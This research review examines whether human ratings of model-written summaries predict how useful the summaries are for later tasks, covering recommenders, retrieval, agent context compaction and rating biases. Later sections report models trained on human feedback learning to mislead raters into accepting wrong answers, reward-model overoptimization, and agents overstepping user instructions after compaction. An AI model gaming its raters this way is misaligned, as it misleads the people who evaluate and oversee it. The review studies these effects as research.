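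Participants liked different profiles, though. One participant gave Gemini's profile a 7 and the other two models' profiles a 4, although all three were based on the same 15 tracks. Gemini had identified some of the tracks as being for sleep or relaxation.

The true link between profile ratings and recommendation quality may be stronger than it looks. Fans of popular music got better recommendations but didn't rate their profiles any higher, so differences between listeners add scatter unrelated to profile quality. The researchers had also trained the recommender on these same profiles, so it may have learned to work adequately even with ones that people found poor.

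They suggest that a service could write one profile for the listener to read and another for the recommender to use. *Textual User Taste* (2026) also supplements an intrinsic evaluation of taste profiles with four other tests, including whether the profiles help a model rank tracks and search results.

### Ratings of a model's training text

Sometimes the second model learns from a text instead of using it for one task. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compares four kinds of training text: the long step-by-step reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers a question, summaries of that reasoning, explanations of it written afterward, and correct reasoning steps generated by a simple algorithm. The researchers trained models on each kind and asked people how predictable, comprehensible and faithful the texts were.

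Models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning were the most accurate, even though that reasoning got the lowest ratings. People found summaries of it easier to follow, but models that learned from the summaries were less accurate. The algorithm's steps got the highest ratings and improved accuracy the least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) reports a similar order in the ratings, with a statistically significant gap between the raw reasoning and the algorithm's steps on every question.

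A developer who chose training text by these ratings would have picked the worst of the four kinds. But four kinds of text are too few to establish a general negative correlation, and the raters judged how easy the reasoning was to follow rather than how much of it a summary kept. A model may also benefit from training on thousands of long, messy examples and still work better from a tidy summary when answering a customer.

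### How much a summary reveals about its source

Downstream performance might be predictable without knowing the task. *COSMIC* (Darrin, Formont and colleagues, 2024) calls a summary good if a task gives the same result with the summary as with the source. The error rate, Pₑ, is the probability that c(T), the task's result from the source T, differs from ĉ(S), the best prediction of that result from the summary S.

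Their measure of a summarizer is the mutual information between sources and summaries, I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S). H(T) is the uncertainty about which source it is before seeing the summary, and H(T|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Darrin and colleagues prove that mutual information limits the error rate from both sides:

Pₑ ≤ 1 − κ·exp(I(T;S))

Pₑ ≥ R⁻¹(I(T;S))

In the upper bound, κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the sources but not on the summaries. The more the summaries reveal, the lower the highest possible error rate. In the lower bound, R is the rate-distortion function, which gives the least information needed to keep errors below a given rate. Its inverse, R⁻¹, gives the lowest error rate possible with a given amount of information. If a task has m equally likely answers, the lower bound becomes

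I(T;S) ≥ log m − H(Pₑ) − Pₑ·log(m − 1)

where H(Pₑ) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong. For a yes-or-no question, a summarizer whose summaries carried only half a bit of information would lead to errors at least 11% of the time.

Real summaries carry far more than that, and the bounds then barely limit the error rate on any one task. Suppose the espresso machine shop could receive only 1,024 threads, all equally likely, and each summary narrowed the possibilities to four. The mutual information would be 8 bits out of 10. The upper bound on the error rate would be 1 − 256/1,024, or 75%, although tossing a coin gets a yes-or-no question wrong only half the time. The lower bound would be zero, because answering such a question takes at most one bit.

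The upper bound also assumes an ideal predictor with access to every possible thread. A summary containing only a tracking number would identify the thread, so the upper bound would be zero. The ideal predictor could use the number to retrieve message 31, but the shop's second model couldn't. Darrin and colleagues mention the similar risk that a summary may score highly because of hidden traces of its source but be unintelligible to people.

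To test the measure, the researchers estimated mutual information by converting news articles and summaries into lists of numbers and modeling how well the summaries' numbers predicted the articles'. They then ran classifiers on each article and its summary to detect, for example, sentiment or emotion, and counted how often the two labels differed. They also measured how similar the articles and summaries were in meaning, using lists of numbers from another model.

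The study estimated human judgment with SEAHORSE, a set of models trained to imitate people's yes-or-no ratings of summaries. Its "main ideas" score estimates whether people would say a summary contains the main ideas of its source, which is close to informativeness. Its "attribution" score estimates whether they would say everything in the summary comes from the source. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with downstream performance.

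| Task | Main ideas | Attribution | Mutual information | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentiment | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Same verdict on whether ChatGPT wrote it | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Same policy category | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Same emotion | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Similar meaning | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

SEAHORSE's imitation of the main ideas rating was the weakest of these four predictors on every task except policy classification. Darrin and colleagues can't tell whether the imitation is poor or attribution really matters more. Mutual information did better than both imitated ratings on three of the five tasks. But BERTScore, which here compared each summary with its source, did slightly better than mutual information on all four classification tasks.

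These figures compare summarizers' averages. For individual summaries, the researchers found no useful correlation between their information measure and task results, so the measure would not have helped the shop choose between summaries A and B.

The correlations may also be high partly because the summarizers differed so much. An appendix lists 13 models, including one trained on scientific papers and one trained on medical texts. Darrin and colleagues report that such models did very poorly on news. All 13 models are weak by current standards.

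The appendix reports inconsistent correlations in two tables with identical captions. In one, the correlation with preserving sentiment is 0.65 for mutual information and 0.34 for main ideas. In the other, these correlations are −0.04 and −0.15.

Classification also depends less on a summary's details than writing does. A summary of the espresso machine thread could omit the refund and the new card, and a classifier would still detect an annoyed customer. SEAHORSE's scores only imitate human ratings, so they may contain errors that people wouldn't make, but they also avoid some of the noise in a small panel's ratings. The study therefore doesn't show how well actual crowd ratings would have predicted results, even on these tasks.

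### Training a summarizer on scores or on results

In *Integrating Summarization and Retrieval for Enhanced Personalization via Large Language Models*, Richardson, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a small language model, FlanT5-base, summaries of a person's earlier writing or activity to use in personalized tasks from the LaMP benchmark. Vicuna wrote one set of summaries and GPT-3.5 wrote another. The table shows results when FlanT5 had no other information about the person. For the three writing tasks, the score is the word overlap with what the person actually wrote.

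| Task | No summary | Vicuna's summary | GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which paper an author cited (accuracy) | 0.516 | 0.704 | 0.738 |
| Write a headline in a journalist's style | 0.152 | 0.157 | 0.170 |
| Write a title for an author's paper | 0.424 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Rephrase a sentence as a person's tweet | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

Nobody rated these summaries. If crowdworkers had preferred GPT-3.5's, choosing a summarizer by its ratings would have given better results for citations and headlines and made no noticeable difference for tweets. The researchers wrote a different summary prompt for each task, which complicates the comparison.

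For the task of sorting a journalist's articles by topic, the summarizing model was prompted to give only the category that the journalist wrote about most often. This one-line summary raised accuracy from 0.731 to 0.801. A crowd worker comparing it with the articles would presumably rate it very low for informativeness.

*RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) used two methods to train Gemini 1.0 Nano-2, a small model, to write summaries. In the first, another model scored each summary from 1 to 10 based on its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and training rewarded high scores. In the second, Gemini 1.0 Pro used the summary to guess the next activity of the person it described from four options, and training rewarded correct guesses. The second method also gave a small reward for brevity and discouraged the summarizer from drifting too far from its original behavior.

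| Summarizer | Next book (Amazon) | Next place (Google) | Next film (MovieLens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.4% | 48.3% | 60.7% |
| Trained on quality scores | 65.4% | 45.8% | 51.9% |
| Trained on prediction results | 70.9% | 56.0% | 71.9% |

Training the summarizer on quality scores made its summaries less useful for prediction on all three datasets. It helped slightly with inferring a person's favorite genre or category, a broader question that needs less detail. In one plausible but misleading summary, the summarizer trained on quality scores wrote that an Amazon customer was looking for books available in paperback, although the history contained only titles and the customer's ratings.

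The benefits of training a summarizer on prediction results often carried over beyond the training task. Wu and colleagues tested 19 other combinations of task and dataset, and the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in 16. For example, accuracy in predicting someone's next CD rose from 39.7% to 57.3%, although the summarizer had trained only on books. But accuracy in guessing a film viewer's age range fell from 27.4% to 24.6%. PaLM-2 S also made better predictions from the new summaries, so the improvement didn't depend entirely on Gemini 1.0 Pro.

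Training on prediction results didn't clearly make the summaries harder to read. No person rated them, but Gemini 1.5 Pro compared summaries from before and after training and rated the new ones more readable in 62% of film comparisons, 71% of book comparisons and 84% of place comparisons, excluding ties. Scores from a standard formula based on word and sentence length, where higher means easier, rose from 60 to 64 for films and from 12 to 20 for books but fell from 47 to 23 for places. Wu and colleagues argue that the formula suits user summaries poorly.

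Gemini 1.5 Pro's preferences only partly predicted which summaries worked better. For films, it preferred summaries from models trained on prediction results to those from models trained on quality scores by 56% to 44%, and for places by 54% to 46%. For books, it preferred summaries from models trained on quality scores by 61% to 39%, although they led to fewer correct predictions. When the researchers allowed longer film summaries, task results generally improved, but Gemini rated the summaries' quality lower.

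All this evidence concerns a model's judgments, not crowd workers'. Workers might have noticed the invented interest in paperbacks, or they might have skimmed the 50 titles, missed it, and rated the summary 4.

### From an article to a summary to a picture

A summary can also serve as instructions for an image model. In *MMCIG*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that summarizes a news article that has no pictures and draws a cover image from the summary. Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B wrote the summary, and DALL-E 3 or one of two other image models drew the picture.

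The researchers hired 80 Mechanical Turk workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well existing news photographs matched the summaries that came with the articles. Photographs chosen by the researchers' selection method averaged 3.85, compared with 3.60 for photographs picked at random from those that people had already marked as suitable. These ratings tested the data for training the image models, not the pipeline's summaries.

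In a further evaluation, people rated generated pictures for realism and how well they matched the summary. These pictures also came from the articles' original summaries, not Llama's or Qwen's. The best version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, one of the image models, averaged 3.02 for matching the summary, compared with 2.60 before extra training. Nobody rated the summaries, so there are no summary ratings to correlate with the picture ratings.

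Checking a picture only against its summary also misses errors in the summary. If a summary reports a fire at the wrong hotel, a picture that matches it perfectly still gets the top score. Comparing the picture with the article's photograph is better at catching such errors. Kim and colleagues did this with CLIPScore, an automatic measure of similarity. The table shows results for two image models without extra training.

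| Source of the summary | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | 52.1 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.6 | 63.4 |

Changing the summary moved the average by less than one point, while changing the image model moved it by about 12. DALL-E 3 tended to draw in a cartoon-like style, which probably explains much of the difference between image models. If results hardly depend on who wrote the summary, even perfect ratings of summarizers can't predict much about the average picture. Individual pictures could still depend heavily on their summaries.

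### Passages that people call relevant

When a system looks up passages and writes answers from them, people can label the passages as relevant or not, and these labels play much the same role as ratings of summaries. Salemi and Zamani compared such labels with the answers a model produced in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024).

For each question, a search program retrieved 50 passages of up to 100 words from Wikipedia, and T5-small used them to answer. The researchers tried several ways of judging each passage's relevance: using existing human labels, checking whether the passage contained the correct answer, asking another model (Mistral 7B), and using their own method, eRAG. eRAG gives T5-small one passage at a time and scores its answer. The table shows Kendall's τ between the average relevance of the 50 passages and the quality of the final answer.

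| Task | Human labels | Passage contains the answer | Mistral's labels | eRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions typed into Google | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Trivia questions | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need several facts | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| Checking claims | 0.04 | not applicable | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Conversation | 0.01 | not applicable | −0.01 | 0.50 |

The human labels barely predicted how good the answers were. Their τ never exceeded 0.22 with either of the two search programs, whichever way Salemi and Zamani scored a set of passages. Labels from Mistral, used in place of human judges, were usually even worse. The model that would use the passages predicted their usefulness much better.

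The weakness came partly from how the researchers applied the human labels, which marked whole Wikipedia pages as relevant. The researchers counted every passage on a marked page as relevant, but an article about a city might answer a question about its population in one passage and describe its tram network in the next 20. Human labels for each passage would probably have worked better.

T5-small is also tiny, at 60 million parameters, so it may fail to use passages that a current model could use easily. The researchers tried a version with 220 million parameters, but only to check that eRAG still worked. Relevance also differs from summary quality, because a passage can be relevant and well written but add nothing to the other 49 passages. These results make it plausible that crowd ratings of summaries would also predict a model's answers poorly, but they don't show how poorly.

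### Agents that continue from a summary

Language model agents that work on long tasks, such as fixing software, build up a record of every command and result until it no longer fits in their input. *Slipstream* (2026) describes the usual solution, compaction, in which the agent pauses while a model summarizes the record, then continues with the summary in place of the record. Compaction is now routine in long tasks, so a growing number of summaries are read only by a model.

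*RECOMP* (2023) describes a way to compress retrieved documents into summaries before a language model uses them. It used signals from the end task to train the summarizer to produce useful summaries, and the shorter input caused only a small drop in performance.

Two 2026 studies of compaction measure what happens after a summary replaces the earlier context. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) takes long tasks that an agent has already completed successfully and stops them partway through. The model under test summarizes the work so far, and the same agent tries to finish from the summary. Since the agent has succeeded once, a failure suggests that the summary lost or distorted something, although the agent could also fail a second attempt by chance.

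*CompactionRL* (2026) isolated the effect of the summary by keeping the agent that did the work fixed and changing only the model that wrote the summaries. Unlike the image pipeline's averages, the number of software problems the agent solved depended strongly on which model wrote the summaries, so there was a difference that good ratings could predict. To improve the summaries, however, the researchers didn't use ratings. They trained one model both to summarize and to do the task, with success on the task as the reward.

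According to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), coding agents may have to rediscover what they had just learned when a summary compresses recent work too heavily. This problem may not show up in success rates, because an agent might still finish the task using more time and computation.

Crowd workers would find these summaries hard to rate. *RECAP* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which asks for progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data the next agent needs. A worker could easily judge whether a summary has all these parts and reads clearly. But to check whether it left out a crucial file name, the worker would have to read the full record, which was too long for the agent.

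A clear list of next steps may even mislead the agent that uses the summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) reports that most of 29 compaction prompts from widely used systems ask for decisions and next steps. After compaction, an agent can't tell a plan that the summarizer made up from a fact that an earlier command established. In the espresso machine thread, for example, a summarizer might add "send a replacement" as the obvious next step even though the customer had asked for a refund. The paper proposes splitting the summary into entries and having a model check each one against the record, removing those that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations.

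## Why well-rated summaries can fail and poorly rated ones succeed

If the espresso machine shop hired a thousand workers to rate each summary, the average ratings would contain almost no noise, but summary A could still outscore summary B and lead to the wrong reply. At least six causes could produce such a mismatch. It is often unclear which one is responsible without a new experiment, because the causes overlap and most studies measure only part of the chain from summary to rating to task result.

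### Raters don't know what the summary is for

In another invented version of the thread, the shop has promised the customer one of three remedies: a refund, a replacement or a repair. One summary ends smoothly, saying that after a difficult few weeks the shop apologized and agreed on a solution. The other is clipped: "Parcel lost. Refund promised. Customer annoyed." Workers who don't know what the summaries will be used for might well prefer the smooth one.

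Suppose the three remedies are equally common, and the smooth summary would read the same whichever one the shop had promised. Then "refund", "replacement" and "repair" each have a one-in-three chance of being right, so no reader of that summary, however good the model, can name the right remedy more than a third of the time on average. Almost any model can copy the remedy from the clipped summary.

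Readers can guess the remedy more accurately if one remedy is more common. If 80% of these customers get refunds, a reader who always guesses "refund" is right 80% of the time. A clue in the summary, such as a mention of a new card, would also help. A cautious reader could ask the customer, but the customer would then have to repeat what the shop has already agreed to.

Summaries of real work tend to lose some kinds of detail more than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examines 44 sessions in which people worked with coding agents and a summary replaced the earlier conversation. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had set, and another step checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall and 93.8% of the feature requirements, but they dropped 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions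 about what to leave alone. A rater who saw the features covered might give such a summary a 4 or 5, and the agent might then edit a file that the user had told it not to touch. The rating is a guess, because nobody collected ratings of these summaries.

*Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about what the session will need later. On this view, a rater who doesn't know the task can't judge the prediction well.

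However, raters may notice that the remedy is missing even if they don't know the task, since almost anyone reading about a dispute wants to know how it ended. Not knowing the task matters more when the missing detail looks minor, like the new card. Even raters who know the task may not know what information the second model needs to do it.

The shop could isolate this cause by randomly dividing its workers into three groups. The first would get the usual instructions. The second would also learn that a model will write the next reply from the summary alone, and the third that a model will sort the threads by product. The third group is included because any extra instruction might make workers more careful. If the second group's ratings predict reply scores best, workers' ignorance of the task was part of the problem.

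### Missing facts leave nothing to look at

Omissions are harder for raters to catch than false statements, because the summary contains no statement to check against the source. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, make this point about summaries that are accurate in every sentence but leave out a decision or a condition. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) found that at least 70% of the summaries from each model it tested left out key information. Those models are old, but according to *OmitEHR* (2026), evaluations still find that omissions are the most common failure when language models summarize medical records.

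People miss many flaws even when they are looking for them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people then read the summaries, with the source available and no time limit, and listed every problem they could think of. They found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and 45% of the time when a model suggested eight criticisms.

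People who saw suggested criticisms also gave lower ratings. They rated summaries that a model had written in the ordinary way 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.6 from people working alone. The suggestions probably didn't just lead people to make invalid criticisms, because the writers of the flawed summaries judged about the same share of criticisms valid with suggestions (71%) as without them (73%).

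Even experts can miss many of a summary's omissions. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to mark important content that was missing from medical summaries. In unaided reviews lasting about 11 minutes each, they marked 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified. A crowd worker who spends a minute or two on a summary, and isn't specifically looking for omissions, presumably finds fewer.

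Collecting more ratings makes it more likely that someone notices that a summary omits the refund, but it doesn't correct the average rating. If each worker has an independent 27% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.73⁵, or 79%, which is a good reason to look at the lowest rating as well as the average. But if workers who notice the omission take off 2 points, the expected drop in the average is only 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 points. A repeated sentence that every worker notices and marks down by 0.6 points lowers the average more. Even with unlimited ratings, a summary that includes the refund but repeats a sentence would still have a lower average rating than one that omits the refund and repeats nothing.

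It is unclear whether people find omissions harder to spot than other errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors. The difference is much larger for models. Fox and colleagues gave model judges pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one flaw. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports an even wider gap among models checking answer keys, which caught 71% to 86% of wrong additions but only 10% to 15% of omissions. Replacing human raters with a model may therefore lead to more missed omissions.

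Invented content can do as much damage. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* traces each of 35 failed agent runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was following an entry in a summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the earlier record, and three contradicted it.

Fox and colleagues' paired notes suggest an experiment to test why workers rate incomplete summaries highly. The shop could delete one fact from a complete summary and have workers rate both versions, giving half of them a list of the facts in the thread. If only the workers with the list rate the incomplete version lower, the others failed to notice the omission. If neither group does, the workers don't think the fact matters, probably because they don't know the task.

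Deleting every trace of a fact is hard. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the facts in their clinical notes appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed their checks. The shop would need to make sure that the second model couldn't infer the refund from a remark elsewhere in the summary.

### Good writing may raise the other scores

A worker who finds a summary pleasant to read may also rate it as more informative, which psychologists call a halo effect. If this effect is strong, workers credit a polished summary with content it doesn't have.

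The best recent evidence is mixed, and part of it suggests that ratings do predict how well summaries work in later tasks. Liu and colleagues drew 1,820 source texts from five collections, including Chinese novels, science news and European law. Raters on Prolific saw each text with six summaries in random order. They did not know that one was written by a person and the other five by models. Three raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities and ranked all six.

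The human summaries led on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 led on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. This suggests that making a summary easier to read doesn't raise all its scores. Raters also preferred the human summaries overall, ranking them above any given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

These raters were unusually good at telling the qualities apart because Liu and colleagues selected them for it. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test that required their scores to correlate at 0.65 or more with an expert's on every quality. Most workers who let one impression influence all their scores would have failed. A weaker halo effect could still have narrowed the human lead without reversing it. Liu and colleagues measured no downstream task, so we can't tell from their results whether the more informative summaries were more useful.

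Less carefully selected workers do let their judgment of one quality affect their judgment of another. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had Prolific workers check model outputs, including news summaries, for ten kinds of error. Some outputs had been written for a different request from the one shown. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither depends on the request.

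Tone also affected how workers judged factual accuracy. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or assertively, then checked 300 outputs themselves. Workers missed more factual errors in the assertive outputs. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, but the workers reported more.

This evidence is about the effect of confidence. It can't show the effect of grammar because fewer than 1% of the outputs had fluency errors. Summaries from current models probably have few such errors too. If nearly all of them are grammatical, grammar can't explain why one gets a higher informativeness score than another, but a confident tone or a tidy layout might.

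A correlation between style and informativeness scores is weak evidence of a halo effect, because a model that writes well may also choose content well. To vary style and content separately, the shop could write four versions of a summary: polished and complete, polished without the refund, clumsy and complete, and clumsy without the refund. Each worker would rate only one. If the polished version gets a higher informativeness score than the clumsy one with the same facts, style is raising the score. If that increase is as large as the drop from leaving out the refund, the halo effect is big enough to make the shop choose a polished summary without the refund over a clumsy, complete one.

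### Conciseness scores can punish useful detail

A worker who wants only the gist of a thread about a lost parcel may see the tracking number as clutter and take a conciseness point off a summary that includes it. But someone who has to trace the parcel needs that number, so the summary marked down may be the one that works better for that task.

Shortening a record can make it less useful to a later agent, but in one study most of the loss came from summarizing summaries. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tests agents that pass on what they have learned to a successor. A successor that received the complete record did about as well as the agent with the original experience. When the writer had the full record but had to summarize it in 300 characters, the successor scored 0.72 to 0.92 marks lower. When each writer had only the previous note and its own experience,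 scores dropped by another 1.82 marks with GPT-6.1 Sol and another 1.08 with GPT-6 Astra, although the notes were no shorter.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an extreme case, which it calls context collapse, in which a model rewrote its accumulated notes and abruptly shortened them. According to *Agentic Context Management* (2026), the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, lower than with no notes. A worker shown only the 122 tokens would have had little reason to give them a low rating for conciseness.

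Which details a summary keeps seems to matter more than how many it keeps. *SuffiCE* (2026) trains agents to write better summaries of their own work and measures how many three-token sequences survive from the history that the summaries replace. After training, the summaries kept 76.9% of the sequences that the agent later reused, compared with 28.6% before training and 8.8% with a competing training method. The case studies in *CompAct-Bench* suggest that some tasks are harder than others to continue from a summary because of how densely the crucial information is packed. The benchmark finds that the amount of material doesn't explain the difference. In *SWE Context Bench* (2026), summaries helped coding agents more than raw logs, which were often too long and noisy to reuse. Summaries that explained exactly what had caused a bug worked better than ones that vaguely named the problem.

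None of these studies collected conciseness ratings, and people don't always prefer shorter summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, found that people liked their model's summaries partly because they were longer. Adjusting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred them to human summaries by about five percentage points, to around 65% for the larger version of the model. However, all the summaries were under 48 tokens, so an extra detail took only a second or two to read.

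A conciseness scale is meant to penalize only unneeded detail. If workers knew which details the task required, they might not penalize them, so this cause may largely result from the first one. Researchers could test this by adding to a summary either a sentence that gives the new card or an equally long one that gives a fact about descaling. If both sentences lower the conciseness score equally but only the one about the card improves the reply, workers are penalizing useful detail. Repeating the test with workers who know the task would show whether that knowledge removes the penalty.

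### A model may not read the way people do

Crowdworkers rate summaries as human readers, so their ratings may be a poor guide to how well a summary works when a model uses it. A model may extract the right information from broken sentences that confuse people, or its output may change because of wording that people would ignore.

*Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Fried, Ou and Krojer, 2023) measured both the fluency and the usefulness of generated image captions meant to pick out one picture from ten very similar ones. For 100 sets of pictures, three Mechanical Turk workers read each caption, chose the picture they thought it described, and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. The researchers also had a model, ALBEF, choose pictures for the full test set.

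Their method, PICL, builds a caption word by word and scores each possible next word as

Lᵏ · S¹⁻ᵏ

S is the probability an ordinary captioning model gives the word. L is the probability that CLIP, a model that matches text with images, assigns to the right picture given the caption so far. Raising k, which ranges from 0 to 1, favors captions that single out the picture over captions that read naturally. Two older methods, emitter-suppressor and incremental RSA, make a similar trade-off without a separate model for L.

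| Captions | Fluency rating | People chose correctly | ALBEF chose correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 4.76 | 81.7% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary captioning model | 4.80 | 48.7% | 54.2% |
| PICL | 4.07 | 65.7% | 77.3% |
| Emitter-suppressor, tuned for ALBEF | 3.59 | 54.0% | 77.5% |
| Emitter-suppressor, kept more fluent | 4.54 | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Incremental RSA, tuned for ALBEF | 2.87 | 50.7% | 64.3% |
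| Incremental RSA, kept more fluent | 4.23 | 53.3% | 62.9% |

The ordinary captions got the highest fluency rating and helped people least. A typical one described a wooden bookshelf with many books on it, which was fluent and true but fitted several of the pictures. PICL's captions were rated 0.73 points less fluent, but people using them chose the right picture 17 percentage points more often. But making the emitter-suppressor captions more readable did raise people's accuracy, from 54.0% to 63.7%, while ALBEF's accuracy fell.

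Across the seven rows, fluency ratings correlate at about 0.44 with people's accuracy and −0.13 with ALBEF's, but seven rows are far too few to trust either number. The human captions are also both fluent and informative, so a text doesn't have to be less fluent to be useful.

Fried and colleagues tuned each method's trade-off to maximize ALBEF's accuracy on other pictures, which helps explain why ALBEF tolerated garbled captions. The captions might have confused a different model as much as they confused people. The result also may not carry over to summaries, which are much longer than captions, or to writing a reply, which is more complex than picking a picture.

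A summary's wording can affect a model even when the facts are intact. In one case in *CompAct-Bench*, all twelve summaries kept the central fact, but agents finished quickly or ran out of attempts depending on how certain the summary made that fact sound. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that overconfident summaries led a model to answer more often but less accurately. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) finds that agents working from a summary are more likely to keep working after the task is finished. A shop's customer service agent, for example, might send a customer a second apology and a second refund.

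People might not do better than the agents. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study also trusted assertive text too much, and these agent studies had no human readers for comparison. To compare them, the shop could write the same facts as polished prose, as a bare list, in broken English, and in hedged and confident versions. People and several models would answer the same questions from each version, while other workers rated the versions. At least one of the models should have had no part in writing or tuning the summaries. If the ratings predict people's results but not the models', the shop needs separate tests for summaries that models will read.

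### Choosing by ratings favors whatever pleases raters

Any of these mismatches can grow when a developer uses ratings to choose summaries or to train the model that writes them. If workers like a warm closing sentence, a model trained on their ratings will learn to write one.

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early, influential version of such training at OpenAI. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, about 65,000 pairs in all. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which summary people would prefer, then trained a summarizer to earn a high reward:

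reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x. The fraction compares the summary's probability under the new summarizer, π, with its probability under the original one, π₀. The second term penalizes summaries that the original would rarely have written, and a smaller β lets the new summarizer differ more from the original.

With light training, people preferred the new summaries more often. With further training, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries even more, but people liked them less. Eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

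That result shows a gap between predicted and actual preferences. It doesn't show a gap between preferences and usefulness, because nobody used the summaries for a task. People who compared the summaries could still tell that the quality had fallen, so new human ratings would have revealed the problem.

New ratings may miss errors that training has made harder to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models trained on human feedback to answer questions and write programs. Training raised people's approval by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points in two question-answering tests and by 14.3 in programming, but hardly improved correctness. People also became more likely to accept wrong answers as right. The paper doesn't cover summarization. In the closest test on summaries, by Wu and colleagues, training on a model's quality scores made user summaries less useful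 for predicting what people did next.

Using ratings to choose among finished summaries is safer than using them to train a model. Suppose the shop generates 16 summaries of each thread and keeps the one with the highest rating. If ratings follow a bell curve, the highest of the 16 averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If ratings also have a linear correlation of 0.3 with usefulness, the chosen summary is on average 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations more useful than the mean. Choosing by ratings does harm only if the relationship bends or reverses among the highest-rated summaries. Training makes that more likely because it can produce kinds of summary that were absent when the developer checked the ratings.

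Quality scores and results can also improve together. In *CompactionRL*, a model scored summaries from two agents, only one of which had been trained to summarize. That agent's summaries averaged 4.00 for preserving the task's requirements, compared with 3.67 for the other agent's, and 3.53 for recording the current state of the work, compared with 3.28. On tasks where both agents needed summaries, it succeeded 38.10% of the time, compared with 28.57% for the other agent. Those percentages could represent as few as 8 and 6 successes out of 21, so the improvement may be partly luck. The scoring criteria also named what the agent needed, unlike a general question about informativeness.

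A direct experiment would train two copies of the same summarizer, one on crowd ratings of its summaries and the other on scores for replies that a separate model writes from its summaries. At regular intervals, new workers would rate summaries from both copies, and the separate model would write replies from those summaries to be scored. If the first copy's ratings kept rising while its reply scores stalled or fell, training on ratings would be the likely reason. The second copy's reply scores would show whether the replies could still improve.

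## Measures that predict downstream performance better

The surest way to find out how well a summary works is to use it for the task and score the result. But the espresso machine shop can't write ten points for every thread and mark every reply, so it needs a measure that takes less work and tracks reply scores better than ratings do. There are several candidates, but researchers have mostly tested them against human ratings, so there is little direct evidence that they predict task results better.

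### Answering questions from the summary

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) introduces QAEval, which checks whether a summary contains the facts in a reference summary written by a person. A program picks out the noun phrases in the reference, such as "a new card", and a model writes a question that each phrase answers, such as "Where does the customer want the refund sent?" Another model answers the questions using the summary being tested, or gives no answer if it can't find one. The score is the share of questions whose answer matches the original phrase.

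QAEval ranked the 16 *SummEval* models much as the experts' relevance ratings did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the best version of ROUGE. Among summaries of the same article, QAEval's τ was only 0.22.

One reason is that QAEval often rejects correct answers. In a check on older news summaries, exact matching accepted 31% of the model's answers, but a person accepted 84%. For example, exact matching treats "The February assassination" and "The killing of Lebanon's former PM Rafiq Hariri" as different answers, although they refer to the same event. When a person answered the questions and checked the answers, QAEval's correlation with ratings of individual summaries rose from 0.31 to 0.58, although that test covered only four summarizers and ten topics. Current models should make fewer of these mistakes.

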